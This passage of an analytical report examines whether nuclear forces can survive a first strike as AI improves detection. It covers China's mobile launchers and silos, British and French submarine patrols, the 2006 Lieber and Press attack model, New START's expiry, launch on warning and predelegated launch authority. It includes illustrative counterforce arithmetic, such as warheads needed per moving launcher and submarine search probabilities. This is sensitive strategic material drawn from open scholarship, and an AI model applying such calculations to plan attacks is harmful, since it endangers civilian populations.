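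Green and Long (2017) replied that Glaser and Fetter had committed the "fallacy of the last move" by leaving out how the United States would respond to China's countermeasures. China can build decoys, but the United States can learn to recognise them, as rivals routinely do in long military competitions. The objection is fair, and AI gives the United States new ways to search. But China can counter those too, so the objection doesn't show who will be ahead at any given time.

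### Retaliation that was never assured

Wu's 2020 study used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test China's forces against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. It found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. The force was especially vulnerable in 2000, before China had any DF-31 missiles. China had some by 2010, but Wu still found it far from certain that even one warhead would get through.

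Models like this depend heavily on numbers that nobody outside the two governments knows, such as how often the attacker would find a launcher. Tecott and Halterman repeated and extended Wu's analysis in *The Case For Campaign Analysis*. They recommend giving the model a range of plausible values for each uncertain input and reporting the resulting range of outcomes, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single answer based on a best guess.

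A former Chinese colonel was more confident than Wu, saying in ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* (November 2020) that China could retaliate after a first strike. The two views are compatible, since Wu's last scenario was already ten years old. But a retired officer has an obvious reason to say that deterrence works.

### A much larger force

The next table compares the force Glaser and Fetter studied with more recent estimates from the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* and from Kristensen and Korda.

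| Part of the force | 2015 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | about 20 | about 340 (January 2026) |
| Mobile launchers for missiles that can reach the American mainland | about 25 | 116 (January 2024) |
| Missile submarines | 4 | 6 |
| Range of submarine missiles | 7,000 km | 9,000 km or more |

Most of the silos are in three new fields. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China paraded a new mobile missile, the DF-61, in September 2025. It looks much like the existing DF-41.

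The newer trucks also carry more warheads. Of the 116 truck launchers, 88 have a missile with one warhead and 28 have the DF-41, which can carry up to three. Together they could deliver 172 warheads, compared with 25 in 2015.

### Li's calculation with present numbers

The following is a rough illustration, not a forecast. It keeps Li's 14-minute flight time, road density and blast radius, and changes only the number of launchers.

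| Speed | Warheads per launcher | For 20 launchers | For 116 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2–4 | 40–80 | 232–464 |
| 40 km/h | 8–16 | 160–320 | 928–1,856 |
| 90 km/h | 40–80 | 800–1,600 | 4,640–9,280 |

In 2007 the United States had enough warheads for every row of the table. It now has 1,770 deployed warheads, and aiming two at each of China's 340 silos would use 680 of them. That would leave about nine for each mobile launcher, which is enough to destroy a truck moving at 40 km/h where roads are sparse, but not where they are dense. Such an attack would also leave the United States with few deployed warheads to deter Russia.

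In practice the attacker would be worse off, because only submarines close to China could strike within 14 minutes. The eight or nine American submarines normally at sea together carry about 640 to 900 warheads, and some of them are in the Atlantic. The United States could load more warheads from storage, but that would take time.

Better sensors would help the United States in two ways. First, they could show which silos are empty. If only 150 contained missiles and the United States knew which ones, it would need 300 warheads for them and could spare about 12 for each truck. This may be realistic, since the Defense Department already claims to know roughly how many silos China has loaded. Second, they could cut the delay before launch. If the last sighting of a truck is 14 minutes old when the missiles leave, the truck has twice as long to drive as it would if they left immediately, and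 the attacker needs four times as many warheads. At 40 km/h, even with sparse roads, the attacker would need 3,712 warheads for the whole force.

The larger force also makes it harder for the United States to limit damage. In 2015, destroying 60 per cent of the 25 trucks would have left ten warheads, the lower end of Glaser and Fetter's range. With 172 warheads on trucks, the United States would have to destroy about 94 per cent of them to leave ten, and any warheads that survived in silos or at sea would add to that number. Missile defence would intercept some of the surviving warheads.

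### Most warheads are still in storage

All of this assumes that the trucks have left their bases carrying warheads. On a normal day most have not, because nearly all of China's roughly 620 warheads are in central and regional storage.

According to reports that Glaser and Fetter cite, China had one central warhead storage site and six regional ones. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of the seven, it would have a 48 per cent chance of destroying them all. The same attacker would have almost no chance of destroying all of 116 dispersed trucks. AI would add little to an attack on storage sites whose locations the United States already knew. It could help more by detecting when warheads began to leave, because they travel in special rail cars and vehicles, on designated routes and with armed escorts. The attacker could then strike before the warheads reached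 the launchers, or destroy a few bridges and tunnels along the way.

In a crisis, China may therefore lose the warheads if it waits to move them, but if it moves them early, the United States may think that China is preparing to fire.

Chinese forces once planned to retaliate slowly. Li describes an official news report of an exercise in which missile crews began to patrol after a simulated nuclear attack. They put the warheads on their missiles on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. Waiting made sense if the crews could stay hidden, but it would give a modern attacker a week to search for them with whatever sensors it still had.

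Li thought China could safely store its warheads apart from its launchers as long as the launchers could hide. In peacetime, China could move a few empty launchers to new hiding places on cloudy days, then send the warheads later in small vehicles. Li warned that if Chinese leaders came to believe the United States could track the launchers, they might decide to put warheads on them permanently. American reports that some mobile units now have warheads during peacetime exercises fit this prediction but don't confirm it, since China may have other reasons for the change.

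### Submarines in shallow seas

China's Type 094 submarines, which the US Navy calls the Jin class, were reportedly about as noisy as the Soviet submarines of the 1970s that the US Navy learned to follow. Their first missile, the JL-2, also had such limited range that a submarine based on Hainan had to sail at least 5,300 km, through straits and into the open Pacific, to threaten the American mainland. Glaser and Fetter estimated that this would take 11 to 15 days, plenty of time for American forces to find it.

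China has since refitted the submarines with the longer-range JL-3, so they can patrol closer to China. Glaser and Fetter had suggested using the Yellow Sea or the Bohai, the gulf nearest Beijing, as a bastion. They calculated that an American nuclear barrage would probably miss a submarine hiding there.

A missile fired from the Yellow Sea needs a range of about 10,000 km to threaten cities on the American west coast and 12,000 km for the east coast. The Federation of American Scientists puts the range of China's submarine-launched JL-3 at 9,000 km or more, so it may not reach most of the country from there. The Yellow Sea is also too shallow for a submarine to dive below the 200 metres or so that lidar can reach, and it has less room to hide than in the Pacific. To reach deeper water, a submarine has to pass through straits such as Miyako, where listening arrays on the seabed work best.

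China's submarines still complicate an American strike. China keeps one at sea almost continuously, according to American officials, and each can carry 12 missiles. If the one on patrol has nuclear warheads aboard, the United States would have to sink it at the same time as it attacked all of China's nuclear forces on land. But it is only one submarine, and probably easier to find than any other great power's missile submarines. China is developing a new class, and a quieter submarine would make its retaliation more secure than several more of the present type would.

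### Why China is building

China's motives for its nuclear build-up are disputed, and they affect how it would respond to better American sensors. If China is expanding its arsenal because it fears a disarming strike, better detection should lead it to build more missiles, as Cunningham and Fravel predicted in 2015. If China mainly wants status or freedom to act against Taiwan, it may keep building whatever the United States does.

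Logan and Saunders (2023), in *Discerning the Drivers of China’s Nuclear Force Development*, compared six explanations with the weapons China has built and with its doctrine, infrastructure and policymaking. They found strong evidence for three:

- China wants a force that can survive an attack and retaliate.
- China wants a nuclear "shield" that would discourage the United States from intervening in a war, especially over Taiwan.
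- China wants the kind of arsenal that a great power has.

They found only weak support for the idea that the build-up results from bargaining among Chinese institutions, and the least support for the ideas that China wants nuclear superiority or battlefield nuclear weapons.

Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that China wants to secure its retaliation so that the United States cannot coerce it over Taiwan, and that this is consistent with its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, however, concluded in *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) that China was moving beyond a minimal deterrent and on course to match the United States in the quality of its forces. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, accepts that China's posture looked purely defensive for decades,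 but describes the changes since the late 2010s as alarming.

China's weapons alone cannot show what it intends, because a force that is sure to survive also makes it safer to threaten a neighbour. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* makes this point about both retaliation and threats of first use. It also asks why China turned to silos after spending two decades making its missiles more mobile.

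China may have built the silos because it had become less confident that it could hide its missiles, and silos do not depend on hiding. But recent AI is unlikely to have been the cause, because researchers found the new silo fields in 2021, before most of the advances that now worry analysts. Chinese experts had complained mainly about American missile defences and accurate weapons, and surveillance was one worry among several. Some of the new weapons are also hard to explain by fear alone. Noisy submarines add little to China's security against the United States, though they make its forces look more like those of the other great powers.

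Fear of an American strike is probably the largest single motive for China's build-up, but reassurance about sensors might not stop it. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, distinguishes political from technical causes and reports that Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before dealing with nuclear issues. An American promise to limit radar satellites would not by itself meet that demand.

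### Growth against detection

China has probably added mobile launchers fast enough to stay ahead of AI-aided detection in a war that begins after a long crisis. If all 116 of its trucks for long-range missiles were loaded and dispersed, an American attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would have only a 31 per cent chance of destroying them all. In 2015, when China had 25 such trucks, the chance would have been 78 per cent. No public evidence suggests that the United States has anything close to a 99 per cent chance of destroying each moving launcher in a large country with strong air defences.

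The margin is much smaller in peacetime. CSIS argues, with the campaign against Iran's launchers in mind, that China's concentration on silos leaves its forces more vulnerable in the near term than one would expect from the number of warheads. The warning is fair for a surprise attack, when most of China's warheads would be in a few storage sites, but less persuasive for a crisis, because China has added truck-mounted launchers as well as silos.

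A program that learned to recognise one mobile DF-31 or DF-41 unit leaving its garrison might soon recognise most of the others, because they use similar vehicles and probably similar routines. China would then have to rely mainly on its silos.

Even a successful American strike on the long-range force would leave America's allies in danger. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that also has a conventional role and can reach Japan and Guam. The United States would have to hunt for these launchers at the same time as the trucks that carry the long-range missiles.

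## Britain and France compared with the United States and Russia

Britain keeps its entire independent nuclear force on four submarines, and usually only one is at sea. It has no land-based missiles to fall back on, whereas China would still have its silos if American sensors could track its mobile launchers. But Britain is probably harder to disarm today than China, because no rival is known to be able to find the submarine at sea.

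### What each state keeps at sea

The estimates below come mainly from Kristensen and Korda. The French and Russian warhead loads are averages, worked out by dividing the warheads among the submarines available to carry them.

| State | Missile submarines | Not in long overhaul | Normally at sea | Warheads on each | Other long-range nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4 | 3 | 1 | about 40 | none |
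| France | 4 | 3 | at least 1 | about 80 | about 50 aircraft |
| United States | 14 | about 12 | 8–9 | 80–100 | 400 silo missiles, 65 bombers |
| Russia | 13 | about 11 | uncertain | about 64 | 126 silo missiles, 198 mobile launchers, 60 bombers |

To disarm Britain in a surprise attack, an enemy would have to sink one submarine and hit a few known sites on land, including the base where the other submarines are docked. About 80 of Britain's 120 operational warheads are assigned to those docked submarines. To disarm France, an enemy would also have to hit a few air bases.

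Suppose an attacker had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding each submarine on the day it chose to strike. It would have a 20 per cent chance of finding Britain's only patrolling submarine, but about one chance in 400,000 of finding all eight if the United States had eight on patrol. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would remove the advantage of having more at sea, but the United States would still have its silo-based missiles and bombers.

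A rich state can also prepare for a breakthrough. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends that the United States develop a wide range of weapons with different weaknesses, including some that it designs but does not deploy. Britain would probably find this harder, since it already struggles to maintain one type of submarine.

### British patrols of up to 200 days

In the 1970s a British missile submarine stayed at sea for about 60 to 70 days. Recent patrols have lasted 150 to 200 days, mainly because repairs to the other submarines have overrun. HMS Vanguard, the oldest of the four, spent more than seven years in one refit. With one submarine out of service, the other three must each be at sea a third of the time. If another breaks down, the remaining two must each be at sea half the time, and a further fault could end the continuous patrol.

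New submarines will not solve the problem soon. When Britain began building the Dreadnought class in 2016, it expected the first to enter service in 2028. It now expects this in the early 2030s, so the Royal Navy plans to keep its present submarines in service for 37 or 38 years. The first American Columbia-class submarine is also about 17 months behind schedule, and the US Navy may extend the lives of up to five older submarines. But the US has a fleet of 14, so it could be one or two short because of delays and still have several at sea.

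Kristensen and Korda think the long patrols may have contributed to operating errors, accidents and personnel problems. Such problems could also make a submarine easier to find, since worn machinery and tired crews tend to make more noise.

Longer patrols give a hunter fewer chances to find a British submarine as it leaves port, when the hunter knows where to wait. Britain now has about two departures a year instead of five or six. However, a hunter that began trailing a submarine might be able to follow it for months, and Britain might have no other one ready to replace it.

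A technical fault could be as serious as detection. Britain has not successfully test-launched a Trident missile in more than a decade, and the most recent attempt failed in 2024. Test equipment attached to the missile caused the failure, and the US Navy uses the same type of missile, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the missiles would work in a war. But if something did go wrong on the one submarine at sea, Britain would have no other weapon to take its place.

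### French growth and the Northwood Declaration

Unlike Britain, France can also deliver nuclear weapons by aircraft. About 40 of its nuclear-capable Rafale fighters fly from land bases and ten from its aircraft carrier. They carry a cruise missile with a range of about 500 to 600 km, so they would have to fly most of the way to a Russian target. In a crisis France could disperse them, which would give an attacker more places to hit, but a surprise attack would probably catch most of them on the ground at bases Russia knows.

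France plans to base two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafales at Luxeuil, in eastern France, by 2035. Kristensen and Korda expect this to roughly double the number of nuclear-capable aircraft. France will also build more warheads and introduce a new class of missile submarine in the mid-2030s. The additional aircraft would help most in a crisis with some warning, but they would not increase the number of submarines an attacker had to find.

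Britain has raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads and plans to buy 12 F-35A fighters that can carry American nuclear bombs. The bombs would stay in American custody, so Britain could not use them on its own. More warheads would let a surviving submarine do more damage but would not make it harder to find.

By cooperating, Britain and France could make an attacker contend with a second submarine sooner than they could by building more. In the Northwood Declaration of 10 July 2025, they agreed that their independent nuclear forces "can be coordinated" and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. They set up a joint Nuclear Steering Group, which first met in Paris that December. For the first time, British officials also watched Operation Poker, an exercise by France's nuclear air force.

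The two countries may now coordinate their submarine patrols. If Britain had only one submarine fit for sea, France could try to have two on patrol. The navies could also keep their submarines in separate waters, which might have prevented the collision in 2009. An attacker would then have to find a submarine from each country, which is much harder than finding one.

This protects Britain only if Russia believes that France would retaliate for an attack on Britain. If Russia doubts that France would, it still has to find only one submarine. The declaration makes French retaliation more believable, but a French president would be risking Paris to avenge London. Sharing patrol plans also means that an enemy that hacked either government might learn about both patrols.

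### Could Russia find them?

Russia is the only rival with both a reason to hunt British and French submarines and a navy built to operate in the Atlantic. The United States has better sensors, but it is an ally. Britain draws its missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, so its worry about the United States is that American support might end.

There is little public evidence on how well Russia can hunt missile submarines. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that published a series on nuclear war, points out that Russia has not shown it can track American ones. Russia might still be able to find a British or French one, but both countries' submarines are very quiet.

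Russia is at a geographic disadvantage because its northern submarines still have to pass Iceland to reach the open Atlantic. It also needs some of its attack submarines to protect its missile submarines near home.

A simple calculation shows how much Britain depends on its submarine being hard to hear. Suppose ten Russian attack submarines searched 10 million square kilometres of ocean, about a quarter of the North Atlantic. In Stefanick's example, ten hunters that could each detect a submarine 10 km away together covered about 48,000 square kilometres a day. If the British submarine moves while they search, the chance that they find it at least once is 1 − e^(−S/A), where S is the area they cover and A is the area of ocean being searched. The last column is for the case in which eight American submarines are in the same water.

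| Detection range | Chance of finding the British submarine in 175 days | Chance of finding all eight American submarines in 175 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 8% | almost zero |
| 3 km | 22% | almost zero |
| 10 km | 57% | 1% |
| 30 km | 92% | 50% |

The search would be harder than the table suggests. Britain and its allies would probably notice ten Russian attack submarines entering the Atlantic and staying for six months. Finding the submarine once would not be enough, because Russia would have to be following it when the attack began. The earlier estimates for towed sonar put its detection range against a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, at the lower end of the table.

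Still, Britain could quickly become vulnerable. If AI helped Russia extend its detection range from 3 km to 10 km, Britain's only patrolling submarine, which now would probably escape notice, would probably be found at some point. Among eight American submarines, there would still be a 99 per cent chance that at least one was never found. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large lead in AI could build a detection network in two to four years, but Russia has no such lead and seems unlikely at present to achieve the range needed to threaten Britain's submarine.

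### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

Even thousands of warheads may not protect a state if its weapons are all at known locations. Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* that this had become true of Russia. They modelled a surprise American attack using standard unclassified formulas. They assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets, and the fastest to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They aimed at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile at every Russian weapon system.

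Russia's forces were in poor condition at the time. Russia had nine missile submarines, and on most days all nine were in port. They had made about two patrols a year since 2000, down from 60 in 1990. American submarines were making about 40 a year. Lieber and Press thought that Russia's mobile missiles also rarely left their garrisons. They believed a gap in Russian radar coverage would hide missiles fired from the Pacific, so Russia's leaders would have almost no warning.

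Under these conditions, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held even if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than expected, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if the silos were 50 per cent harder. Lieber and Press added that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that they did not consider one likely.

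Their tests varied how well the weapons worked, but the result depended more on where the Russian forces were and whether Russia had warning. A single submarine at sea with 64 warheads would have spoiled the attack. In an exchange of letters, Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School argued that assuming Russia could not launch in time amounted to assuming that a US first strike would succeed.

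Wirtz also thought that an American president would have little reason to attack when Russia was unprepared. In a crisis the president might have a reason, but Russia would probably send its submarines to sea and move its missiles out of garrison. Lieber and Press had themselves accepted that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail.

Other critics questioned the article's picture of Russia. Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, objected to treating shrinking force numbers as a sign of decay, since both superpowers had made large cuts after the Cold War. Between 1990 and 2006 the United States halved its land-based missiles and cut its missile submarines from 33 to 14. Safranchuk (2006) reported that Russian experts also thought the article exaggerated the poor condition of their country's forces.

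Even a successful attack might have left the United States worse off. Wirtz estimates that it could have killed or injured around 25 million Russians. It would also have used up almost all of the American long-range arsenal, leaving the United States with fewer weapons than Britain or France until it could rebuild.

The criticisms show that the model was a poor guide to what an American president would do, but they do not refute its narrower conclusion that a large arsenal can be exposed if it stays in port and in garrison. Russia has since improved its position. In 2006 some experts expected it to have as few as 150 intercontinental missiles by 2010, but it now has 324 and has added eight Borei-class submarines.

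### How many warheads might survive today

Rethink Priorities estimated that about 990 to 1,500 deployed American warheads and about 450 to 1,240 deployed Russian warheads would survive a first strike. It used figures for American forces in 2018 and Russian forces in 2019. The estimates are judgements based on published research, and the organisation did not model an attack.

The estimate for the United States depends mainly on submarines, nearly all of which were expected to survive. At least three quarters of its silo missiles were expected to be lost. Estimates of the share of Russia's submarine warheads that would survive ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, because it was unclear how many submarines would be at sea and whether the United States could find them.

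Both estimates are probably too high for a surprise attack. They assume that 60 to 100 per cent of bomber weapons would survive because the aircraft could take off in time. But a bomber that escaped at short notice would probably take off without its nuclear weapons, which would still be in storage. Without bombers, the Russian range falls to about 170 to 770 warheads. Counting only the submarines normally at sea gives about 640 to 900 for the United States.

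Even 170 warheads would be about four times as many as Britain normally has at sea, so Russia would still have a second-strike capability by the academic standard.

Each of the last few silos also takes far more warheads to destroy. Rethink Priorities cites a 2001 model in which 720 American warheads severely damaged all but 24 of Russia's 360 silos, and another 360 warheads destroyed only seven more.

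### The attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed how exposed parked bombers can be when it launched small drones, smuggled into Russia in trucks, near several air bases. According to Kristensen and Korda, Russia had about 67 nuclear-capable long-range bombers before 2025 and about 60 after that year's drone attacks. Russia spread many of its aircraft among three additional bases during the year.

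Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used cheap drones to destroy or damage some of the bombers in Russia's nuclear arsenal, the largest in the world. Russia's many warheads had not protected the aircraft meant to carry them. But the attack did not come close to disarming Russia. The drones hit bombers standing in the open at bases that satellites can photograph, and did not have to find submarines or dispersed missile launchers. Russian planners had never expected many of the bombers to survive a nuclear attack.

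Similar attacks could still be dangerous as part of a larger strike. An attacker could use smuggled drones against bombers, radars or mobile launchers in garrison and save its missiles for other targets. Drones would pose little threat to Britain's patrolling submarine, but they could damage one in port and make the next patrol even longer.

### More warheads after New START

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Both countries stayed under the limit partly by loading their missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry. Since the treaty expired in February 2026, both have been free to load those missiles fully. The table uses estimates from Kristensen and Korda.

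| Force | Deployed warheads | Available in total | Could be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| American silo missiles | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| American submarine missiles | 970 | 1,895 | 925 |
| American bombers | 300 | 805 | 505 |
| Russian land-based missiles | 892 | 1,092 | 200 |
| Russian submarine missiles | 704 | 928 | 224 |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 586 | 386 |

The United States could more than double its deployed long-range warheads, from 1,670 to 3,500. Russia could go from 1,796 to 2,606.

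The United States and Russia do not seem close to agreeing a new limit. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. When that period ended, Kommersant's *How the American "better" became the enemy of the good* (2026, in Russian) reported that no talks were under way. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits temporarily, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

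In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

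Extra warheads would do little to protect either country's ability to retaliate. An American submarine could carry about 160 warheads instead of 80 to 100, but it would be no harder to find, and the United States would lose more warheads if it were destroyed.

The additions matter more for a first strike. If the United States loaded its stored warheads, it would again have enough for the 2,890-warhead attack that Lieber and Press modelled. Russia could still defeat such an attack by keeping submarines and mobile launchers hidden, but it could no longer rely on the United States running short of warheads.

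China has more reason to worry. In the calculation based on Li's figures, the United States had about nine warheads to spare for each of China's long-range mobile launchers. If it loaded every stored warhead, it would have about 25 per launcher. That would be enough to destroy a launcher moving at 40 km/h, even where roads are dense, if satellites had only just seen it. But more than a quarter of the added weapons would be on bombers, which take hours to arrive, and loading the rest would take time that China could use to disperse.

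## Launching sooner and delegating authority to fire

A new class of submarine takes years to build, but a government that doubts its ability to retaliate can change how it handles its existing weapons much sooner. It can disperse them early, mount warheads on missiles in peacetime, launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire. Each step makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation but also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

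The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this trade-off the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always fire when the proper authority orders it, and never otherwise. In a chapter of the book edited by Narang and Sagan, Giles Arceneaux and Feaver explain why no state can fully achieve both. Locks, codes and second signatures make an unauthorised launch harder, but after an attack any of these can fail or come too late. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter similarly warned in 1958 that dispersing US forces and keeping them more alert, as he recommended, would raise the risk of an accidental war.

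| Step | What it protects against | What it requires | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersing early | loss of weapons at known bases | hours or days of notice | a rival may think an attack is coming |
| Joining warheads to missiles in peacetime | loss of the depots | trusted crews or good locks | theft, accident, unauthorised launch |
| Launch on warning | loss of the weapons, even if the attacker has found them | sensors and minutes of notice | firing at a false alarm |
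| Predelegation | loss of the leaders or their links to the crews | trusted commanders | a commander firing by mistake |

A state gains little from a step that addresses the wrong danger. AI-aided tracking mainly threatens the weapons. Predelegation doesn't protect a launcher that the attacker has already found, because the attack would destroy the missile before the crew knew they had reason to fire. If the danger is that the first missile will kill the leader, launch on warning may fail too, because there might be nobody left to give the order.

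### Taking warheads out of storage

Clary notes in the same book that many states at first kept their nuclear weapons unassembled, then later accepted some loss of safety in exchange for readiness. He expects the growing threat of disarming strikes to strengthen that tendency. India seems to be moving this way by putting missiles in canisters.

India can do this without letting its crews fire on their own. Arceneaux and Feaver think India probably has its own version of a permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. Political leaders control the codes. There is no evidence that North Korea has such locks, and Pakistan's are reportedly simple enough for its technicians to bypass.

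Dispersing warheads early can backfire, as in the Chinese case, because a rival that sees them leaving the depots may strike before they are all out.

Arceneaux and Feaver use the term "conditional control" for a system in which leaders keep tight control of the weapons in peacetime and hand them to commanders early in a crisis. This avoids years in which officers can fire the weapons at will. But it readies the weapons and gives the military influence over their use in the few days when each side is most likely to misread the other.

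### How many minutes launch on warning leaves

China is the clearest case of a state moving towards launch on warning. American officials call its version "early warning counterstrike". According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the warning. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would need to in a real counterstrike. The Pentagon thinks the more than 100 missiles China has loaded into its new silos are very likely meant for this role.

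The next table shows the flight times from earlier sections minus four minutes. This assumes that every defender has satellites as quick as China's, which overstates Pakistan's capability.

| Attack | Flight time | Left after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile between the United States and China or Russia | just under 30 minutes | about 26 minutes |
| American submarine missile from 4,000 km | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |
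| Submarine missile on a low trajectory from 3,000 km | about 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Indian missile fired at Pano Aqil from near the border | under 6 minutes | under 2 minutes |

The leader must decide, the order must reach the crews, and the missiles must launch within that time. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes, and only the first row allows that much. Launch on warning would therefore protect China's silos much better against American land-based missiles than against nearby submarines. It would still help China, because attacking all its silos from submarines would use up most or all of the warheads the United States normally has at sea.

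Waiting for radar to confirm an attack also uses up most of the longer warning time. If a radar first detects a warhead when it is 4,000 km away and travelling at about 7 km per second, only about ten minutes remain before impact. A leader who acts on satellite warning alone has 26 minutes, but no second source to confirm the attack.

The second source can greatly reduce false alarms, however. Suppose satellites and radars each produced ten false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes. A leader who trusted either one would face 20 false alarms a year. Requiring both at once would reduce that to about one every 260 years, if the errors were independent. Even then, if the chance of a real attack were one in 1,000 per year, about four in five confirmed alarms would be false. And the errors might not be independent, since a hacker might deceive both systems.

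Clary points to the seemingly high rate of false alarms in the known history of the American and Soviet systems. China's leaders have the further problem that their system is new, so they have little experience of how often it is wrong.

China also has to put warheads on the missiles before it can launch them on warning from its satellites. Kristensen and Korda found no public evidence that the missiles in the new silos carry warheads, though some might during exercises. The arrival of warheads at the silo fields would be a better sign of a changed posture than the launch of another early-warning satellite.

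Kristensen and Korda do not think China has put several warheads on each missile in these silos. If they are right, China is under somewhat less pressure to fire early, because it would lose only one warhead with each silo destroyed.

China reaffirmed its policy of no first use in November 2025. Launch on warning need not contradict that policy, since the enemy would already have fired. But if the warning were false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

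A state could benefit from merely appearing ready to launch on warning. Clary notes that even a pretended policy makes a disarming strike riskier, because the attacker cannot be sure that the missiles will still be in their silos when its warheads land. A state that only pretended would not risk launching on a false alarm. But its rival might respond by planning a faster attack or by striking the warning sensors first.

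### Giving commanders authority in advance

Predelegation deals with a different danger, that an attacker will kill the leaders or cut them off. Suppose an attacker has an independent 80 per cent chance of silencing each person who can order a launch, and each of these people has a one in 1,000 chance per year of ordering one without good cause. Nobody knows the real figures, but these illustrate the trade-off.

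| People able to order a launch | Chance the attacker silences them all | Chance of a wrongful order within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2% |
| 3 | 51% | 6% |
| 10 | 11% | 18% |

In this example, conditional control would cut the chance of a wrongful order within 20 years from 18 per cent to under 1 per cent if ten commanders held the authority for only two weeks each year. But people make more mistakes under pressure. If a commander were ten times as likely to give a wrongful order in a crisis week as in an ordinary one, the chance would be about 7 per cent.

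President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Documents published in Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, show that he began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American airspace. He approved a broader authorisation in May 1957, and officials revised the detailed instructions until 1960. The instructions covered the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, among others. The orders for Strategic Air Command, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, covered the case in which approved procedures had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States and the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

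Eisenhower worried about the "never" side of the dilemma. He tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he thought giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and their authority would last only until they could reach the president or a successor.

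Even so, the conditions were broad enough to include a major assault on large American forces abroad, whether or not the enemy had used nuclear weapons. If Soviet-led armies had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the American commander there could have started a nuclear war. The instructions were also secret, and the public learned of them only in the early 1980s. Secret delegation can make retaliation more likely, but it cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

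Britain's letters of last resort are less open-ended, because a submarine commander opens the letter only after concluding that the country has been destroyed. But the letter governs only what the crew is permitted to do. Arceneaux and Feaver write that British missiles have no electronic locks, so the crew can physically fire at any time. In peacetime the missiles are not aimed at anything, and Britain says a launch could take days to prepare, but the targeting data is on board. Analysts disagree about whether French crews need a code from their government.

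The Soviet Union tried to keep central control and still be able to retaliate if its leaders were killed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If the system detected an attack and could not contact the leadership, it would automatically pass authority to fire to the lower-ranking officer operating it, who would make the final decision.

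Perimeter made a wrongful launch unlikely in ordinary times, because nobody below the top leadership had authority to fire until both conditions were met. It may also have given Soviet leaders a reason to wait during an uncertain alarm, since killing them would not prevent retaliation. But a single event, such as an accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow, might have met both conditions by looking like an attack and cutting off the leadership.

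Little is publicly known about the system's present condition. If Russia still operates it, an attacker would gain less from killing the three people thought to hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch. But the system would not protect Russia's missiles from being destroyed in the attack.

### North Korea's promise of automatic retaliation

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law says that if an enemy attack endangers Kim Jong Un's system for commanding the nuclear forces, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a way to deter an attack on the leadership, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in exercises. The plan can deter Kim's enemies only if they know about it, whereas Eisenhower's instructions were meant to work in secret.

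"Automatically" could equally mean that a machine would act or that officers would carry out orders prepared in advance. The threat could also be a bluff. The condition is much vaguer than the American one for Strategic Air Command, because an attack has only to put the command system "in danger". In a conventional war, a South Korean missile aimed at an ordinary headquarters might be enough.

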